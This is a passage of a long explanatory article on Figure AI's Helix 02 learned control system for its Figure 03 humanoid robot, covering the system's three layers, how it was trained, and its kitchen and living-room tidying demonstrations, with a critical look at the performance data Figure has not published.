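# Figure's Helix 02 humanoid tidies a living room (March 2026)

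## Household robots, learned control and the company Figure

On 9 March 2026 the American robotics company Figure AI posted a video of its humanoid robot tidying a living room. The robot gathers toys, wipes down a surface, throws a pillow back onto the couch and turns off the television. A learned control system called Helix 02 runs the robot, and Figure presented the video as a sign that the system can take on a new chore with new data and no other changes.

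Helix 02 is the model and Figure 03 is the robot, but reporters often confuse the two. Ngo (2026), in *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*, wrote of "the robot, Helix 02", and Blockchain News' *Figure Helix 02 Humanoid Robot Autonomously Cleans Living Room* (2026) contains the same mistake. In *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy*, the post that went with the video, Figure credits everything to Helix 02 and never names the robot. Folowosele (2026), in *Figure showcases Helix 02 powered humanoid robot cleaning a living room autonomously*, identified it as a Figure 03. Figure's clearest wording is "Helix-02-equipped humanoids", from its post *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*.

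A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Engineers call a fixed, saved set of those weights a checkpoint. Two identical Figure 03 robots running different checkpoints may differ greatly in what they can do.

### Why a living room is hard for a machine

Engineers can arrange a factory around a robot so that parts always arrive in the same position and orientation, under the same lighting. Living rooms aren't set up for robots, and toys lie wherever a child dropped them, so a robot has to find each one by camera and work out how to grip it from whichever side it approaches.

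Cloth is harder for a robot to handle than a rigid object. A wooden block keeps its shape, so three numbers for position and three for rotation describe exactly where it is. A towel can't be described so briefly, because it hangs, folds and bunches, and every touch changes its shape. Figure also says that furniture creates narrow paths, that many actions need both hands, and that others require the robot to free one hand in the middle of a job.

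The robot must also keep its balance. When standing still, it stays upright only while its centre of mass is above the area its feet cover. Suppose a robot of 61 kilograms, the weight Figure gives for Figure 03, picks up a 5-kilogram bin of toys and holds it 40 centimetres in front of its own centre of mass. The combined centre of mass moves forward by 5 × 40 / 66, or about 3 centimetres. With 20 kilograms, the most the robot can carry, the shift is about 10 centimetres, a large part of the length of a foot. The robot has to lean back or step to compensate, which changes what its arms can reach. Roboticists call walking and handling objects as one continuous behaviour loco-manipulation, and it is difficult mainly because the two interfere with each other in this way.

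### From hand-written rules to learned policies

The traditional solution uses one controller for walking and another for moving the arms. A state machine, which is a set of hand-written rules, determines which controller runs when. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the January 2026 post that announced the system, gives the resulting sequence as walk, stop, stabilize, reach, grasp, walk again, and calls the handoffs slow and brittle. For example, if a towel starts to slip while the robot is in its "walk" state, and no engineer wrote a rule for that, the robot keeps walking and drops the towel.

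Figure is selling an alternative to the old method, but the research literature supports its main point about that method. *Humanoid Agent via Embodied Chain-of-Action Reasoning with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025) describes classical humanoid control as mostly separating walking from handling objects. But Figure's contrast omits a middle ground, in which engineers write whole-body controllers that use equations for the robot's physics to coordinate its arms and legs. According to the survey *Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation* (2025), methods built on such explicit physical models have been central to the field for three decades. These methods trade accuracy against speed, because a more faithful model of the body takes more computation and a falling robot must respond quickly.

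Some researchers combine learned and model-based control. *Safe Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation via Combined Model and Learning-based Control* (2026) reviews systems that use one for the legs and the other for the arms, and gives the unpredictability of learned control as the reason. That unpredictability is a real objection to Figure's approach, and it isn't clear that more data would fix it.

The learned alternative is a policy, a trained network that takes in camera images and joint positions and outputs movement commands many times a second. If a toy rolls away, the next image shows its new position and the next command can adjust, so engineers don't have to plan for that case in advance. The work of adding a new chore shifts from writing code to collecting examples, which is what Figure means when it says tidying the living room required "no new algorithms" and "no special-case engineering".

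With learned control, engineers lose the ability to inspect the rules. They cannot open the network and find the line that deals with towels, so they have to run a policy many times and measure how often it works. The strictest measure is the success rate, the share of trials in which the robot completes the whole task. Other measures give partial credit. In *ω-0* (2026), researchers told a humanoid to sweep crumpled paper off a bed into a dustpan and empty it into a basket, and scored each attempt out of four points. A robot that swept up every scrap and then spilled the paper while turning round would earn two points, but a success rate would count the attempt as a failure. A single video does not show a robot's success rate or its average score over many trials.

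### Demonstrations, teleoperation and practice in simulation

Most household robot policies are first trained by imitation. A person performs the chore while sensors record it, and each moment of the recording pairs the sensor readings with the person's next action. Training adjusts the network until its output for each recorded situation is close to the recorded action.

For *HoMMI* (2026), researchers collected 200 demonstrations of a laundry task in which the robot picks a cloth off a table with both hands, looks around for a bin, moves to it, bends and drops the cloth in. They varied the position of the bin and the objects between demonstrations, and the trained robot learned to look sideways for a bin it couldn't see. A comparison version that relied on ordinary colour images from the demonstrator's point of view consistently failed to grasp the cloth and pressed the table hard enough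 to trigger a safety guard. The researchers suspected that the view through the robot's cameras differed too much from the view in the human demonstrations.

Teleoperation avoids that mismatch because a person controls the robot remotely, and the recording comes from the robot's own cameras and joints. In *Pixel* (2026), researchers had a robot approach a coffee table while lowering its body, pick up a toy, sidestep to a basket and drop the toy in, which is similar to part of Figure's living room cleanup. They added 288 teleoperated demonstrations of the toy task and 141 of tidying a pillow to study training on human and robot recordings together. Teleoperation is expensive because every minute of data occupies a robot and an operator.

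Larger projects need many hours of demonstrations. *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026) covers chores such as loading a washing machine and folding shirts and sweaters. On-policy corrections address a known weakness of imitation. A policy that makes a small error can end up in a situation that no demonstration covered, where it is likely to make a bigger one. People supply these corrections while the policy is controlling the robot, so the corrections show how to recover from mistakes the policy actually makes.

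An operator can also use teleoperation to control the robot during the performance itself, which causes a lot of confusion about robot videos. A run is autonomous if no person controls the robot during it, even if every example the robot learned from came from a teleoperator. A viewer watching the video may have no way to tell whether the run was autonomous or teleoperated.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy without examples of the right action. The policy tries an action, a scoring rule rewards or penalizes the outcome, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. A robot learning to carry a full laundry basket, for example, falls in its early attempts, so engineers train it in simulation, where falls cause no damage and thousands of copies can practise at once. They also vary the simulated conditions between copies, such as the slipperiness of the floor or the weight of the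 basket, so that the finished policy doesn't depend on details the simulator gets wrong. Figure trained the balancing part of Helix 02 entirely in simulation.

### Models that take instructions

A policy trained only to put cloths in bins can't follow a request to fetch the bowls. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy that takes camera images and a verbal instruction and outputs robot movements. Google DeepMind established the approach in 2023 with RT-2. Developers usually start with a network already trained on huge numbers of images and texts, then train it further on recordings of robots at work. The network learns what a bowl looks like and what it is called from the images and texts, and learns the movements for picking one up from the recordings.

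Helix 02 is a vision-language-action (VLA) model with three layers, one for understanding scenes and language, one for turning sensor data into joint movements, and one for balance. The instructions Figure lists for it include "Walk to the dishwasher and open it" and "Carry the bowls to the counter".

Training usually starts with pretraining, the broadest stage, before the model learns any particular job. The model then learns one chore from task-specific data, sometimes only a modest amount. For example, *Pixel* lists 189 demonstrations for trash disposal, a task that starts with a coffee cup left on a couch.

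A robot trained this way can do well in a test and still fail in a different room. In *Low-Cost Mobile Bimanual Manipulation for Long-Horizon Toilet Cleaning* (2026), researchers tested VLA policies on one household job. They moved the objects and the dirt between trials but kept the same toilet model, cleaning tools, lighting and background. The researchers list this lack of variation as a limitation, and other tests often share it.

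"Zero-shot" refers to success beyond the training examples, but research groups define it differently. In the tests Figure ran later in 2026, it means that the robot worked in homes and with objects that were not in the task-specific data, although Figure had trained it on the chore itself.

### The company

Brett Adcock, who also founded the electric-aircraft company Archer Aviation, started Figure in 2022. When the company announced its first robot in March 2023, the machine existed only as a rendering. Ackerman (2023), in *Figure Promises First General-Purpose Humanoid Robot*, was generally sceptical of such announcements but took an interest in Figure's staff. The company had hired more than 40 engineers from places such as Boston Dynamics, Tesla and Waymo, and its technology chief, Jerry Pratt, had led the team that came second in the finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a US military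 research agency's robot contest.

Entrepreneur reported that Figure's early plan was to build a complete humanoid, get it to handle objects the way people do, and put it into the labour force. Figure's vision statement lists household help and care of the elderly as longer-term goals, alongside "building new worlds on other planets".

Adcock defended the human shape to TIME in 2024 by arguing that "the world was built for humans", so a robot that interacts with it in the same way can take over a huge range of tasks. The argument has some merit, since stairs, door handles and dishwashers all suit a body of roughly human size with hands at roughly human height. But a humanoid also has to keep its balance, a problem that a robot on a wide wheeled base mostly avoids. Adcock also claimed at the time that the previous model, Figure 02, could do 80% to 90% of manual human tasks. About a year and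 a half later the company was calling the tidying of a living room "incredibly difficult", so the earlier claim is best taken as salesmanship.

In early 2024 Figure agreed to put robots in a BMW plant in South Carolina and, within weeks, raised $675 million from backers including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, at a valuation of $2.6 billion. On 16 September 2025, according to Intel Capital's *Figure Exceeds $1B in Series C Funding at $39B Post-Money Valuation* (2025), the company announced more than $1 billion in further commitments, at a valuation of $39 billion including the new money. That was 15 times the earlier valuation. Figure said it would spend the money on manufacturing, computing power and collecting data, including video of people. The News International's *Nvidia eyes major investment in Figure AI robotics* (2026) reported in October 2026 that Nvidia was in talks to invest another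 $1 billion.

### The Figure 03 robot

Figure launched its third humanoid, Figure 03, on 9 October 2025 (Robotics and Automation News, 2025). It is 5 feet 8 inches (1.73 metres) tall and moves at up to 1.2 metres a second, an easy walking pace. The height and speed come from the manufacturer's specification sheet.

Figure's *F.03 Battery Development* reports that the battery holds 2.3 kilowatt-hours, enough for five hours at peak performance. That is an average draw of about 460 watts. Figure's first robot carried its battery in an external backpack, but Figure 03's battery sits inside the torso, and its steel and aluminium case forms part of the robot's structure. The robot charges by stepping onto a wireless stand, which delivers 2 kilowatts through coils in its feet, so a full charge takes at least an hour and ten minutes. Figure also required that the pack emit no flames if a single cell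 fails catastrophically.

The hands matter most for household work. Each has five fingers and a camera in the palm, which keeps an object in view when the robot reaches into a cabinet and its arm or the door blocks the view from the head. The fingertips are softer than those of Figure 02, so more of their surface touches the object the robot is holding. A sensor in each fingertip detects forces as small as three grams, which Figure compares to the weight of a paperclip. The company says this is sensitive enough to detect that an object is about to slip. Figure designed the sensors itself after concluding that those on the market wouldn't survive real use.

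Other changes are for the people in the house. Foam covers the places where a moving joint could pinch a finger, and washable textiles replace the hard machined surfaces. Figure 03 weighs 9% less than Figure 02 and takes up noticeably less space, which helps it move between a couch and a coffee table. It also has a fast wireless link, which Figure says lets the whole fleet upload terabytes of recordings from its work to train later versions of Helix.

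## How Helix 02 controls the whole body (February 2025 to January 2026)

Figure announced the first version of Helix in February 2025. It controlled a humanoid's head, torso, arms and fingers, but not its legs. The announcement, Figure's *Helix*, describes the design as a way around a trade-off between generality and speed. A vision-language model, a network trained on images and text from the internet, can recognize almost any household object but is too large to run hundreds of times a second. A small policy can run that fast but usually copes only with objects and tasks like those in its training data. Helix used both, and Figure named the vision-language model System 2 and the small policy System 1, after psychologists' labels for slow, deliberate thought and fast, automatic thought.

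System 2 had 7 billion parameters (also called weights) and ran 7 to 9 times a second. Each time, it took in a camera image, the positions of the wrists and fingers, and a command such as "Pick up the desert item". It then produced a single vector, a list of numbers that condensed the parts of the scene and command that mattered for the task. Engineers call this kind of vector, which people can't read as they would a sentence, a latent.

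System 1 was about 88 times smaller than System 2, with 80 million parameters, and ran 200 times a second (200 hertz, or Hz). It took in more recent images and joint positions of the same kinds, along with System 2's latest vector, and produced targets for 35 separate movements, from bending single fingers to tilting the head. At these rates, System 1 produced between 22 and 29 sets of targets for every new vector. If two robots are passing a bag of cookies and the receiving robot's hand drifts to the left, System 2's vector is out of date for about the next tenth of a second. It still encodes "hand over the bag", and System 1 can follow the hand in the meantime.

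Figure trained the two networks on about 500 hours of teleoperated behaviour, gathered from several robots and operators. The recordings came without instructions, so Figure used another vision-language model to write the command that would have produced each clip. Figure then trained System 1 and System 2 together. Whenever System 1's output differed from what the teleoperator had done, the training procedure adjusted the weights in System 1 and, working backwards through the vector, the weights in System 2. Engineers didn't have to define what the numbers in the vector meant, because training favoured any encoding that made the movements more accurate. On a real robot, the image behind each vector is slightly old when System 1 uses it, so Figure also added a delay to System 2's inputs during training to train System 1 for this.

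The results were good for so little data, which Figure says was under 5% of the size of earlier VLA datasets. Two robots running identical weights put away groceries that neither had handled in training. When asked for "the desert item", a robot picked up a toy cactus. Figure says its robots handled thousands of new objects "in systematic testing", but it doesn't say how many times they failed, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate.

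### Parcels, towels and dishes

A week later Figure announced that Helix was sorting parcels. The robot had to take each parcel from a moving conveyor, turn it so that a scanner could read the label, and pass it on. According to Figure's *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics*, 8 hours of carefully chosen demonstrations were enough to train the policy. Figure discarded slow and failed demonstrations but kept those in which an operator recovered from a chance event, such as a parcel sliding unexpectedly. A policy trained on the remaining two-thirds of the data handled parcels 40% faster than one trained on all of it.

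Figure changed System 1 at the same time. The original version used images from one camera, which made distances hard to judge. The new version combined images from two, which alone raised throughput by 60%. Figure also added a way to estimate the position of the hands from the robot's own camera images, so that a policy trained on one robot's recordings could run on others whose sensors and joints differed slightly.

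A third technique, which Figure calls "sport mode", needed no retraining. System 1 outputs movements in short chunks. Sport mode compresses a chunk of 200 steps into 160 and runs them at the usual 200 steps a second, so a movement that would have taken one second takes 0.8. With speed-ups of up to 50%, the robot worked faster than the people who had taught it. Beyond that, it became too imprecise, and the time lost to resets cancelled out the gain.

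Three months later, Figure's *Scaling Helix* compared the same network trained on different amounts of data. With 10 hours of demonstrations, the robot took 6.84 seconds per parcel and turned 88.2% of labels the right way. With 60 hours, it took 4.31 seconds and got 94.4% right. Performance was still rising at 60 hours, so more data would probably have helped.

But Figure had changed the network again. It added a short visual memory, so that the robot no longer re-checked sides of a parcel it had already turned to the camera. It also added a record of the robot's recent positions, which reduced long pauses, and a measure of the forces on the robot, which let it stop pressing down once it touched the conveyor. Enlarging one part of the network by 50% then cut the time to 4.05 seconds a parcel, with label accuracy "above 92%". In its headline claims, Figure reports about 95% accuracy at that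 speed, which is a little too high if the larger network was less accurate than the smaller one. Figure concluded that it had needed both more data and a better architecture.

Figure's next reports are in tension with that conclusion. In *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry*, Figure reported that the architecture from the parcel work had learned to fold towels with a new dataset and no changes to the model or training settings. The robot picked towels from a mixed pile, traced their edges with a thumb to find the corners, and put back the extras when it grabbed more than one. Tao (2025) reported in *After doing the laundry, Figure AI humanoid robot loads the dishwasher* that Helix was also loading a dishwasher by early September 2025. In *Helix Loads the Dishwasher*, Figure again credits new data alone, and lists separating stacked plates and passing a glass from one hand to the other among the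 robot's new skills.

The two accounts are compatible if the claim is narrow. Figure spent months improving System 1 for parcels, and the improved version then learned to handle towels and dishes from data alone. The memory and sense of force that parcel sorting required would also be useful for towels. Being able to add a chore by collecting recordings is a real advantage, and the evidence suggests that Figure could do so at least twice in 2025. It is less clear how well the robot did those chores because, unlike the parcel posts, the posts on towels and dishes give no times or accuracy rates.

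Models with the same architecture can also have different weights. An architecture is the arrangement of a network's parts, and Figure can train one arrangement separately on towels and on dishes, which produces two sets of weights, or checkpoints, with different skills. In February 2025 the company stressed that a single set of weights covered everything Helix did. In September it wrote that "the same Helix model" had sorted parcels, folded towels and loaded dishes, which could mean one checkpoint or three. Figure used a separate checkpoint for each of three chores when it tested a later model, Helix 2.5, in September 2026, according to PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a summary on a Korean machine-learning forum.

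### From walking commands to whole-body control

While training Helix to control the robot's arms, Figure worked on walking separately. In March 2025, Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* introduced a walking controller trained entirely in simulation. Thousands of virtual Figure 02 robots, each with slightly different physical properties, walked over varied ground and had to cope with trips, slips and shoves. The scoring rule rewarded them for keeping to a commanded speed, saving power and staying up when pushed. It also rewarded them for resembling recordings of human walking, because reinforcement learning alone often produces a gait that works but looks nothing like a person's. Figure then ran the finished network on ten real robots without adjusting it for any of them.

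At this stage the robot had one learned system for its arms and another for its legs. Figure brought the two closer together in September 2025, when its *Project Go-Big* described a version of Helix that produced walking commands as well as arm and hand movements, after training on video of people moving around their homes. Someone could tell the robot to "go to the fridge", and the network would steer it there through the clutter.

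The walking commands specified only how fast to move forwards or sideways and how fast to turn. That is enough to cross a room, but not to make the robot lift a dishwasher door with its right foot while standing on its left leg, or push a drawer shut with its hip. Those movements require the network that moves the arms to also control the legs joint by joint, which is the main thing Helix 02 added.

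### The three layers of Helix 02

Figure announced Helix 02 on 27 January 2026. It extended System 1 and System 2 and added a new layer, System 0, beneath them.

| Layer | Inputs | Output | Rate | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 2 | Camera images and verbal instructions | A sequence of goal vectors | Not published | Not published |
| System 1 | Head and palm cameras, fingertip touch, joint positions, System 2's vectors | Target positions for every joint | 200 Hz | Not published |
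| System 0 | Joint positions and movement, motion of the robot's body, System 1's targets | Motor commands | 1,000 Hz | 10 million |

System 2 handles scenes and language. Like its 2025 predecessor, it began as a pretrained vision-language model, as PyTorchKR notes, but it can follow longer instructions. Figure contrasts "Pick up the ketchup", from the first Helix, with "Go back to the top rack and pick up the cups". The second command involves a place, a movement and a set of objects, and "go back" depends on what the robot was doing before. System 2 turns such a command into a series of vectors, one stage after another. It does not plan footsteps or coordinate the arms and legs.

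System 1 turns those vectors and everything the robot senses into a target position for each joint in the legs, torso, head, arms, wrists and fingers. The first Helix used only camera images and joint positions as sensor input. Helix 02 also uses the cameras in Figure 03's palms and the touch sensors in its fingertips, and Figure says Helix 02's policies are the company's first to depend on either.

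Figure chose four small tasks to show why the new senses matter. The robot picks a single pill out of a medicine organizer while its hand blocks the head cameras' view of the pill. It pushes exactly 5 millilitres out of a syringe, which requires adjusting the force as the plunger's resistance varies. It also unscrews a bottle cap and picks small metal parts from a jumbled box. The tasks are well chosen, and touch plausibly helps with all of them, but a stronger test would have been to switch off the touch sensors and count how often the robot failed. Figure made that kind of comparison for its parcel robot in 2025 but published none for Helix 02.

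System 0 keeps the robot upright. It computes motor commands five times for each set of target positions it receives from System 1. If System 1 directs an arm to reach towards a high shelf while holding a stack of plates, the plates pull the robot forward, and System 0 has to adjust the hips, knees and ankles while the arm is still moving. System 0 has no cameras, and it detects an object the robot picks up only through the effect of its weight on the joints and body.

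The systems run at different rates because errors develop faster in some tasks than in others. At its top speed of 1.2 metres a second, Figure 03 travels 1.2 millimetres between two System 0 commands and 6 millimetres between two sets of System 1 targets. If System 2 still runs at 7 to 9 Hz, which Figure has not confirmed for Helix 02, the robot travels 13 to 17 centimetres between two System 2 vectors. That would be too far if System 2 had to place the feet, but it only has to indicate the next job, such as the dishwasher.

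### How Figure trained System 0

Figure started with more than 1,000 hours of recorded human movement, and hasn't said where the recordings came from. A person's limbs are not the same length as the robot's, and human joints move in ways that motors can't quite copy, so software had to convert each recorded pose into angles for the robot's joints, a process called retargeting. If someone in the recordings squats to lift a laundry basket, retargeting produces a series of angles for the robot's ankles, knees, hips, spine and arms that result in a similar squat.

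Those angles are not enough to make a robot squat, because they don't specify how hard each motor has to push to reach them. The robot's weight is also distributed differently from a person's, so it might fall over if it copied the poses exactly. Figure used reinforcement learning in simulation to solve both problems, rewarding the network for keeping the simulated robot close to the human motion. Falling takes the robot far from that motion and lowers the reward, so the network also learns to keep it balanced.

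This approach is easier to extend than the one behind the 2025 walking controller. That controller's scoring rule was specific to walking, so engineers would have had to write separate rules for crouching, turning and reaching. With System 0, Figure used the same goal for all of these movements, which was to match what the person did. System 0 probably depends somewhat on the recordings as a result, and it may poorly follow movements that no person in the data made, such as bracing a foot against a wall to pull open a stuck door.

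Figure ran the training in more than 200,000 simulated environments at once and varied the physics between them so that the network wouldn't rely on the simulator's inaccuracies. Even if each environment ran no faster than real time, one hour of training would add up to about 23 years of practice. Figure says the trained network transferred directly to its robots and works across the whole fleet.

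The company also says System 0 replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++ code in its earlier control software. That number doesn't show whether the robot moves better. Figure hasn't said what the code did, but the company already had a learned walking controller, so much of the code must have dealt with other things. It would be more useful to compare how often the robot fell or dropped something on the same tasks with the old software and with the new network. Figure may well have made that comparison, since it would be odd to replace so much working code without one, but it hasn't published the results.

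### One instruction, from words to motors

Figure has not published a record of how each layer responds to a command such as "Walk to the dishwasher and open it", but the layers' inputs and outputs imply roughly the following.

System 2 receives the command and an image of the kitchen. Its earlier training lets it pick out the dishwasher among the cabinets. It then outputs a vector that encodes something like "approach that", but doesn't specify a route or footsteps.

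System 1 combines the vector with the current camera images and joint positions to produce new targets for the whole body every 5 milliseconds. The legs start to step, the arms swing and the head turns to keep the dishwasher in view. If a chair is in the way, it appears in the images and the next targets can take the robot around it. Underneath, System 0 sends a new command to the motors every millisecond. If one foot lands on the edge of a mat and the ankle tips, the joint readings change at once, and System 0 can correct the ankle before System 1 produces its next targets.

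When the robot gets close, System 2's vector changes from approaching to opening. It isn't clear what triggers the change. In the first Helix, System 1 also estimated how much of the task was complete, which made it easier to chain behaviours, but Figure doesn't say whether Helix 02 still does this.

The hand now reaches for the door and blocks the head cameras' view of the handle, but the palm camera still has it in view. When the fingers close, the fingertip sensors register contact, and System 1 can tighten the grip until it is firm enough to pull. If the fingers slip off, the force readings drop to zero and System 1 can try again without a new vector from System 2. Once the door starts to move, its weight pulls on the arm, and System 0 leans the body back to compensate. The door swings down into the space in front of the robot's shins, so System 1 has to move the feet back or to one side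 while the hand holds the handle.

In Helix 02, System 1 always controls the legs, so the robot can step at any point in a movement if its training data contained something similar. A state machine would need a rule for stepping backwards while holding a door with one hand.

### Four minutes in the kitchen

When Figure announced Helix 02, its main evidence for all this was a four-minute video of a robot in a full-sized kitchen. The robot walks to a dishwasher, unloads it, carries the dishes across the room and stacks them in cabinets, then reloads the dishwasher and starts it. When its hands are full, it shuts a drawer with its hip and lifts the dishwasher door with its foot. Figure says that nobody intervened or put the robot or the dishes back in position partway through. It believed this was the longest and most complex task that a humanoid had completed autonomously.

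Helix had already loaded a dishwasher in September 2025, but Figure classed that as an upper-body task. The new run required the robot to walk while holding dishes. The hip and foot movements, which a velocity command could not have produced, show that System 1 used the legs for more than getting around.

At 200 Hz, System 1 puts out 48,000 sets of joint targets in four minutes, and at 1,000 Hz System 0 puts out 240,000 sets of motor commands. Figure counts 61 separate actions in the run, so each took about four seconds on average, or nearly 800 sets of targets and 4,000 sets of motor commands.

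The 48,000 outputs may come from far fewer decisions. In the parcel work, System 1 produced its movements in chunks of many steps, taking in new sensor data after each chunk. If Helix 02 does the same, the network runs far fewer than 200 times a second. Figure later described two Helix 02 robots making a bed, and wrote that each robot updates its predictions "tens of times per second" and makes "thousands" of decisions in two minutes. At 200 decisions a second, each would make 24,000 in that time. Figure's numbers are promotional and may be loose, but they fit the chunk explanation better.

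The 61 actions are the more meaningful count, because a mistake in any of them could spoil the run. If each action succeeds 95% of the time and the robot can't recover from a failure, its chance of completing all 61 is about 4% (0.95^61), or one run in 23. At 99% per action, the chance rises to 54%. To finish nine runs out of ten, the robot would need to succeed at each action more than 99.8% of the time.

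Figure mentions "implicit error recovery", so the real robot can fumble a cup and still finish the run, and its true odds for a given level of skill are better than these. But the calculation shows why the number of attempts matters. With enough takes, a robot that completes this task once in 23 tries could produce the same video as one that completes it nine times out of ten, but only the second is close to being useful in a kitchen.

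The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* made the same complaint when the video came out. It noted that Figure gave no error rates or number of attempts, and that nobody could tell how the robot would manage in a kitchen with a different layout. It also pointed out that the dishes were plastic. A plastic cup is light and survives a drop or a hard squeeze, so the robot can recover from mistakes that would have ended the run with a wine glass. The Decoder still considered the run a notable improvement on earlier demonstrations, provided it happened without human help.

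Helix 02 learned its tasks, including the kitchen task, from data that Figure collected in the places where the robot would later work, according to 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a Chinese news report on the company's tests in September 2026. The robot in the video was therefore probably working in a kitchen it had trained in, so the run tested its coordination and stamina. Figure needed further experiments to find out whether the skill would carry over to other people's homes.

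### Is Helix 02 a single neural network?

Figure's announcement divides Helix 02 into three parts that run at different speeds, but also calls it "a single neural system" that connects every sensor to every motor through "a single unified visuomotor neural network". The Decoder also described it as one neural network that controls the robot.

The phrase was easier to defend for the first Helix. System 2 and System 1 were separate networks on separate processors, but Figure trained them together, so an error in a finger's movement could change weights in either one. Mathematically, two networks joined this way are one large function with a bottleneck in the middle.

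System 0 is different. Its training took place entirely in simulation, and nothing Figure has published suggests that recordings of chores adjust its weights. System 1's joint targets have to pass through it before they reach a motor, so the connection from sensors to motors isn't direct, either. The commentator atomsfrontier, in *Slow Token, Fast Action*, describes a design with these features as "three networks at three speeds" and says that the policy "is no longer a single network" but a hierarchy. That is the more accurate description of Helix 02. (The article gives the middle network 80 million parameters. That matches the System 1 of 2025, and Figure has published no size for the one in Helix 02.)

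Figure's use of "single" is still fair if it means that nobody wrote a rule for when to stop walking and start reaching. In Helix 02, one network, System 1, sets the targets for the legs and fingers together, and every step from camera to motor is learned.

Figure has not shown that one set of weights can do every chore, which is another way readers could take the phrase. When Figure moved on to the living room in March 2026, it said Helix 02 had used "the same general-purpose architecture" with new data. As with the towels and dishes of 2025, that leaves open whether the robot that tidied the living room could still unload a dishwasher. Whether one robot can do both matters much more to someone buying a household robot than the number of networks inside it.

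The division into layers has practical advantages, so Figure has less reason to play it down than its wording suggests. Engineers can retrain System 1 on a new chore without teaching the robot to balance again. They can also improve System 0 once and expect every chore to benefit. In 2025 Figure listed the ability to work on each system separately as a strength of the design. The disadvantage is that each layer depends on what the one above passes down. If System 2's vector doesn't distinguish a clean plate from a dirty one, System 1 has to detect the difference in its own camera images, using a network that in 2025 was a small fraction of System 2's size.

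### What Figure has not published

Figure has not released Helix 02's weights or code, so outside researchers can't run the system or test it on their own robots. This is normal for a company selling a product, although the first Helix was built on another organization's open-weight vision-language model, which Figure didn't name.

Figure has also said less about the design of Helix 02 than about the first Helix's. In its 2025 announcement, it gave the size and speed of both networks and explained how it trained them together. For Helix 02, it gave full details only for System 0. It published no size or speed for System 2 and no size for System 1, and it didn't say whether it still trained those two together. It also didn't say whether someone gave the robot one instruction at the start of the dishwasher run or a new one at each stage. System 2 did a considerable amount of planning if it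 arranged all 61 actions from a single command like "do the dishes". If it instead received a dozen or so commands in turn, such as "Carry the bowls to the counter", the achievement lies mostly in System 1 and System 0.

The most important number Figure left out is how many hours of task-specific data the dishwasher required, because the amount of such data largely determines the cost of adding a chore. If unloading a dishwasher took 10 hours of teleoperation, Figure could add dozens of chores a year with a modest staff, but if it took 1,000 hours in one kitchen, the method would be too expensive for ordinary homes. In February 2026 Adcock called task data the main obstacle to a general-purpose robot and planned to spend at least $100 million on data that year, according to TBPN Digest's *Brett Adcock says Figure 4 will be the 'iPhone one moment'* (2026). In September 2026 Figure found that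 Helix 2.5 needed half as much task data as Helix 02 for a similar success rate, but the comparison, as 华尔街见闻 reports it, gives only the ratio.

Figure published no failure rates for Helix 02 in January 2026 either, for the dishwasher or for any of the four tests of touch. It had published them for parcels, to a tenth of a percentage point, when the robot stood at a conveyor and repeated one job thousands of times. A four-minute household task is much slower to repeat, but 100 runs would still take only about seven hours, not counting the time to put the dishes back between runs. That would have been enough to tell a robot that succeeds nine times in ten from one that succeeds half the time.

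## What the robot did in the living room (March 2026)

Figure released the living room video 41 days after it announced Helix 02. The accompanying post lists eight things the robot did, but not in order. Benzinga's *Nvidia-Backed Figure Shows Humanoid Robot* (2026) gives a rough sequence, in which the robot clears and cleans a table, picks up toys, arranges the couch cushions and turns off the television. The other actions happen somewhere among these.

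Blockchain News reports that the video is about two minutes long, but its article gets other facts about the video wrong. Figure's post gives neither a length nor a playback speed. Folowosele wrote that the robot worked at a human pace, but a slower robot would look the same if Figure had sped up the recording.

### The table and the towel

The robot sprays a dirty surface from a bottle and wipes off the mess with a towel. The Rundown Robotics' *Figure's humanoid cleans living room* identifies the liquid as 409, an American household cleaner, while eWeek's *Figure's Humanoid Robot Picks Up Toys, Wipes Surfaces in New Demo* (2026) calls it water. The hand that holds the bottle also has to pull the trigger, and each pull tends to tilt the bottle and spoil the aim.

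Wiping requires the robot to press on the table with roughly the right force. System 1 controls the joints through target positions. Robots of this kind usually press on a surface by aiming for a point slightly below it, so that the arm acts like a spring. Suppose the arm pushes with 5 newtons for every centimetre between the hand and its target. A target 2 centimetres below the tabletop then produces 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water. If the robot misjudges the table's height by 1 centimetre, it presses with 5 or 15 newtons, and at 5 the towel may slide over the stain without removing it. The fingertip sensors could help correct the force, but they have to measure it through wet cloth.

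Friction also drags on the hand against each stroke, so the force on the robot reverses whenever the hand does, and the legs and torso have to keep adjusting. It isn't surprising that The Rundown Robotics wrote that the robot wiped "a bit awkwardly".

The robot keeps the towel on its body when it isn't using it. It unhooks the towel from its arm to start cleaning and whips it over a shoulder to free its hands. At another point, it holds the towel under an arm while moving to the next job.

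The robot doesn't have to be accurate when it whips the towel over its shoulder. Friction keeps a cloth draped over a rounded support from sliding off unless one side hangs much lower than the other. If the cloth wraps halfway round the support and the coefficient of friction is 0.3, the long side can be up to e^(0.3π), or about 2.6, times the length of the short side. Figure 03's textile covering may well grip a towel better than that. So the robot mainly has to swing the towel fast enough for the loose end to clear the shoulder.

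Keeping track of the towel afterwards may be harder. Once it leaves the hand, the fingertip sensors no longer register it, and it weighs too little to make much difference to the load on the joints. If it slides off when the robot bends down for a toy, probably only the cameras could detect the loss, and they may be pointing at the toy. Figure doesn't say whether the robot could have noticed a dropped towel and gone back for it.

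### Toys, blocks and a narrow gap

The robot picks up a bin with both hands, then holds it while scooping blocks into it from a table. When both hands are on the rigid bin, the arms have to move together, because the bin twists or slips if one hand gets 2 centimetres ahead of the other. While scooping, the robot has to hold the bin in place as the blocks make it heavier, even though the sweeping movement would normally pull its body to one side.

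Scooping is a sensible choice because a single sweep could move several blocks. In the kitchen video, the robot averaged about four seconds per action. At that rate, picking up ten blocks one at a time would take about 40 seconds.

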